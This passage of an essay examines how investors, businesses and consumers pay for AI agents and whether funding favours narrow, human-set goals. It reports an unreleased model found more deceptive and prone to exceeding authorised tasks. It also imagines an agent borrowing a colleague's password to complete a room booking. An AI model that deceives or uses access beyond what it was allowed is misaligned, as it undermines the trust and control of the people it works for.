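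However, investors may be paying for the founders more than for their plans. GV writes that the most important companies are "human capital companies at their core", and the founders of Recursive, Ineffable and Discovery Loop had all done well-known work at large laboratories. Investors have also given as much or more to researchers with other plans. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised $8 billion and says it has "one goal and one product". Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* takes the $8 billion figure from The Economist, which also counted 29 new laboratories that had raised $23 billion in two years. Fewer than 35% of them had released anything commercial.

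TypeSafe, a company with a much more limited product, also raised more than Recursive, and at a higher valuation. Its model, Jev, outputs only probabilities, which other software can act on. Infobae's *Una startup de IA que ni cumple un mes alcanzó una valuación* (2026) reports that TypeSafe raised $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion less than a month after Jev's launch.

All these sums are small next to the industry's spending on computing. Nvidia's data-centre business took in about $108 billion in one quarter, according to figures Xinhua reported in November 2026. Discovery Loop's round equals about one day of those sales. Nvidia's customers include cloud companies and governments as well as the largest laboratories, and some of the chips may run open-ended research. But Recursive, Ineffable and Discovery Loop together raised less than $3 billion, so investors are making a fairly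 small bet on new methods alongside a very large one on the existing kind of AI.

### How companies use agents

Customers have less to gain than investors when an AI does something unexpected, and more to lose. Suppose an agent saves an insurer $5 on each form it processes. Originality can't raise that saving much, because the saving can't exceed what the form costs to process. But if a serious mistake costs $2,000, the agent is worth using only if it makes fewer than one such mistake per 400 forms.

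For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Of the 86 surveyed systems in regular use or in trials, about 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. It can choose how to do each task but not which tasks to do. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated test environment with strict automatic checks.

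The same teams mostly bought general-purpose models for narrow tasks. Seventeen of the 20 used closed models, generally the most capable they could get, and 14 used them without further training.

Some teams also kept old models running because a newer one would have broken their workflows. A system that keeps changing its own behaviour would presumably cause more trouble than one planned upgrade. Of the surveyed developers, 80% wanted agents to raise productivity and only 12% wanted them to reduce risk. Pan and colleagues link this difference to how long it takes to measure a reduction in risk. A buyer would find it even harder to measure the benefit of abilities that nobody has thought of yet.

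Customers may set these limits more because models are unreliable than from a lasting preference. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) takes this view, arguing that models were not yet reliable enough to work alone for long. Pan and colleagues, however, think human oversight may last as a deliberate choice. They collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks. The models their interviewees named, such as Claude Opus 4.1, now have much stronger successors. Repeating the survey with current models would show whether customers relax the limits as reliability improves.

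As companies use more agents, they will have a growing reason to let them take more steps between approvals. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. An employee supervising 20 agents that each take one step a minute would get two approval requests a minute if every agent stopped after ten steps, but only one every five minutes if they stopped after 100.

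Longer runs also let mistakes spread further before anyone notices them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 incidents involving agents, notes that users often must choose between approving every step and seeing only the final result. But an agent that works alone for a week on an assigned task is more autonomous without being more open-ended, because someone else still sets its goal.

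### Paying for results

Some customers pay for an agent's results rather than its time. In 2023 Intercom, which sells customer-service software, began charging 99 cents for each query its AI agent resolved. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* lists a new company, Rival Security, that charges only for results. Customers then don't pay for failures, but the pricing also affects which problems the seller wants its agent to work on.

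Suppose a phone company pays an AI supplier $1 for each case the supplier's agent resolves. The company's staff handle the rest, at a cost of $8 each.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per month | 700 | 300 |
| Supplier's cost per attempt | $0.10 | $1.50 |
| Chance that the agent resolves the case | 95% | 50% |
| Supplier's average profit per attempt | $0.85 | −$1.00 |
| Average staff cost saved per attempt | $7.60 | $4.00 |

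The supplier earns $595 a month if its agent passes every hard case straight to the staff, but only $295 if the agent attempts them all. Passing them on is wasteful, because $1.50 of computing would save an average of $4 in staff costs. A fee of between $3 and $8 for each hard case resolved would leave both sides better off, as long as they could agree on which cases were hard.

Suppose the agent discovered that 200 of the easy cases each month come from one confusing line on the phone bill. Rewriting the line would save the company $190 in fees and $80 in staff costs a month. The supplier would lose $170 in profit, so it has no reason to build an agent that looks for such causes. A fee per resolved case rewards the supplier for an agent that works on the problem it is given, even if there is a better problem to solve.

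The company could instead pay the supplier a share of any fall in its total customer-service costs. That would reward the supplier for the discovery about the bill, but the two sides would have to estimate what the costs would otherwise have been. Under either arrangement, the supplier could use an open-ended search, but the objective of the search would be fixed, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

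AI laboratories pay for something similar when they buy scored training environments, which are simulated workplaces where an agent attempts a task and a program checks the result. For example, the agent might have to refund a particular order in a copy of an online shop, and the program would then check the shop's records. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year.

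A laboratory that buys thousands of different environments is paying for breadth, but each environment rewards a specified outcome. If that outcome is a refund, an agent that also spots a pattern of fraud gets the same score as one that only issues the refund. Such environments also best suit work that can be checked quickly and automatically. Pan and colleagues found that most agents in use had no such check on their results, with coding a rare exception. A mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may come to light only much later, when a patient's approval is delayed or someone loses money.

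### Personal agents

Consumers are paying for much broader agents than those in most company workflows. OpenAI's personal agents, Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects, and can act without being asked each time. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive plans and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. In October, CNA quoted Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that Meta's rival agent, Muse, had attracted more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada in a month and a half.

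The number of accounts suggests wide interest in a single system that can do many unrelated things, though it doesn't show how many people rely on the agent or would pay for it. A monthly subscription rewards different behaviour from a fee per case. If a subscriber's agent notices a cancelled flight and suggests another, the supplier earns nothing extra that day, but the user may be more likely to keep subscribing. The supplier also has a reason to limit long searches, because it pays for the computing while the fee stays the same.

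Personal agents can choose some of their immediate goals, but only within an ongoing purpose that their users set. Someone may enjoy an unexpected idea for a birthday present but will not want the agent to use their bank account in ways they didn't expect. Demand for these agents is therefore good evidence that customers want breadth and some initiative, but weak evidence that they want systems that revise their own purposes.

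### What developers hold back

Developers also select between models before customers see them. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people authorised.

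OpenAI gave up a planned release, which is better evidence of selection than a statement of principle would be. But it is only one case, and the deception alone might have been enough to stop the release. The pressure also affected one version of a model rather than the whole line, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI shows a similar preference, ranking human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, September 2026). Microsoft's models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. When the article was published, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

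Both companies' standards count against a system that takes on tasks of its own or pursues its assigned goal too hard. Suppose an agent has to book a meeting room by noon but lacks permission to use the booking system. If it pursued only the booking, it might borrow a colleague's password. Under Microsoft's draft, the agent should instead report that it couldn't book the room. The favoured system has a goal that people can set, limit and cancel, so it fits neither Goertzel's picture of an open-ended mind nor Bostrom's picture of an agent that protects its final goal.

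### Whether money breeds narrow goals

Goertzel criticises AI built solely to pursue "narrow rewards for narrow goals", such as predicting the next piece of text, raising a company's profit or helping a military succeed. He thinks the sources of funding are part of the problem. A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft seems to support him. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* relays a report by The Information that the two companies would treat artificial general intelligence as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits.

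However, a company's goal differs from the goal of the system it sells. OpenAI can pursue profit by selling an agent that plans one person's holiday and fixes another's code, without either user asking it to increase OpenAI's profits. The Pentagon wants military success, so it asks for models that will do anything lawful. If Goertzel's charge is about the range of things AI can do, the evidence is mostly against him, since corporate and military buyers are spending heavily on general-purpose models.

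His criticism is stronger if it is about who chooses the goals. Fixed workflows, fees per case, scored environments and release standards all reward systems for doing what someone else specified. The main exception is the money going into companies such as Recursive, but much of that comes from corporations and their investment arms. Those investors will eventually need customers or buyers for their shares, so they have a reason to steer open-ended research towards products that sell.

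Goertzel's remedy is to decentralise AI, so that thousands or millions of people contribute to it and govern it. He has a stake in this because he is developing such platforms. Decentralisation would probably make AI systems more varied, since different people want different things. It would not necessarily make each system more open-ended, because some people, like the Moltbook owner who disliked surprises, will want predictable agents.
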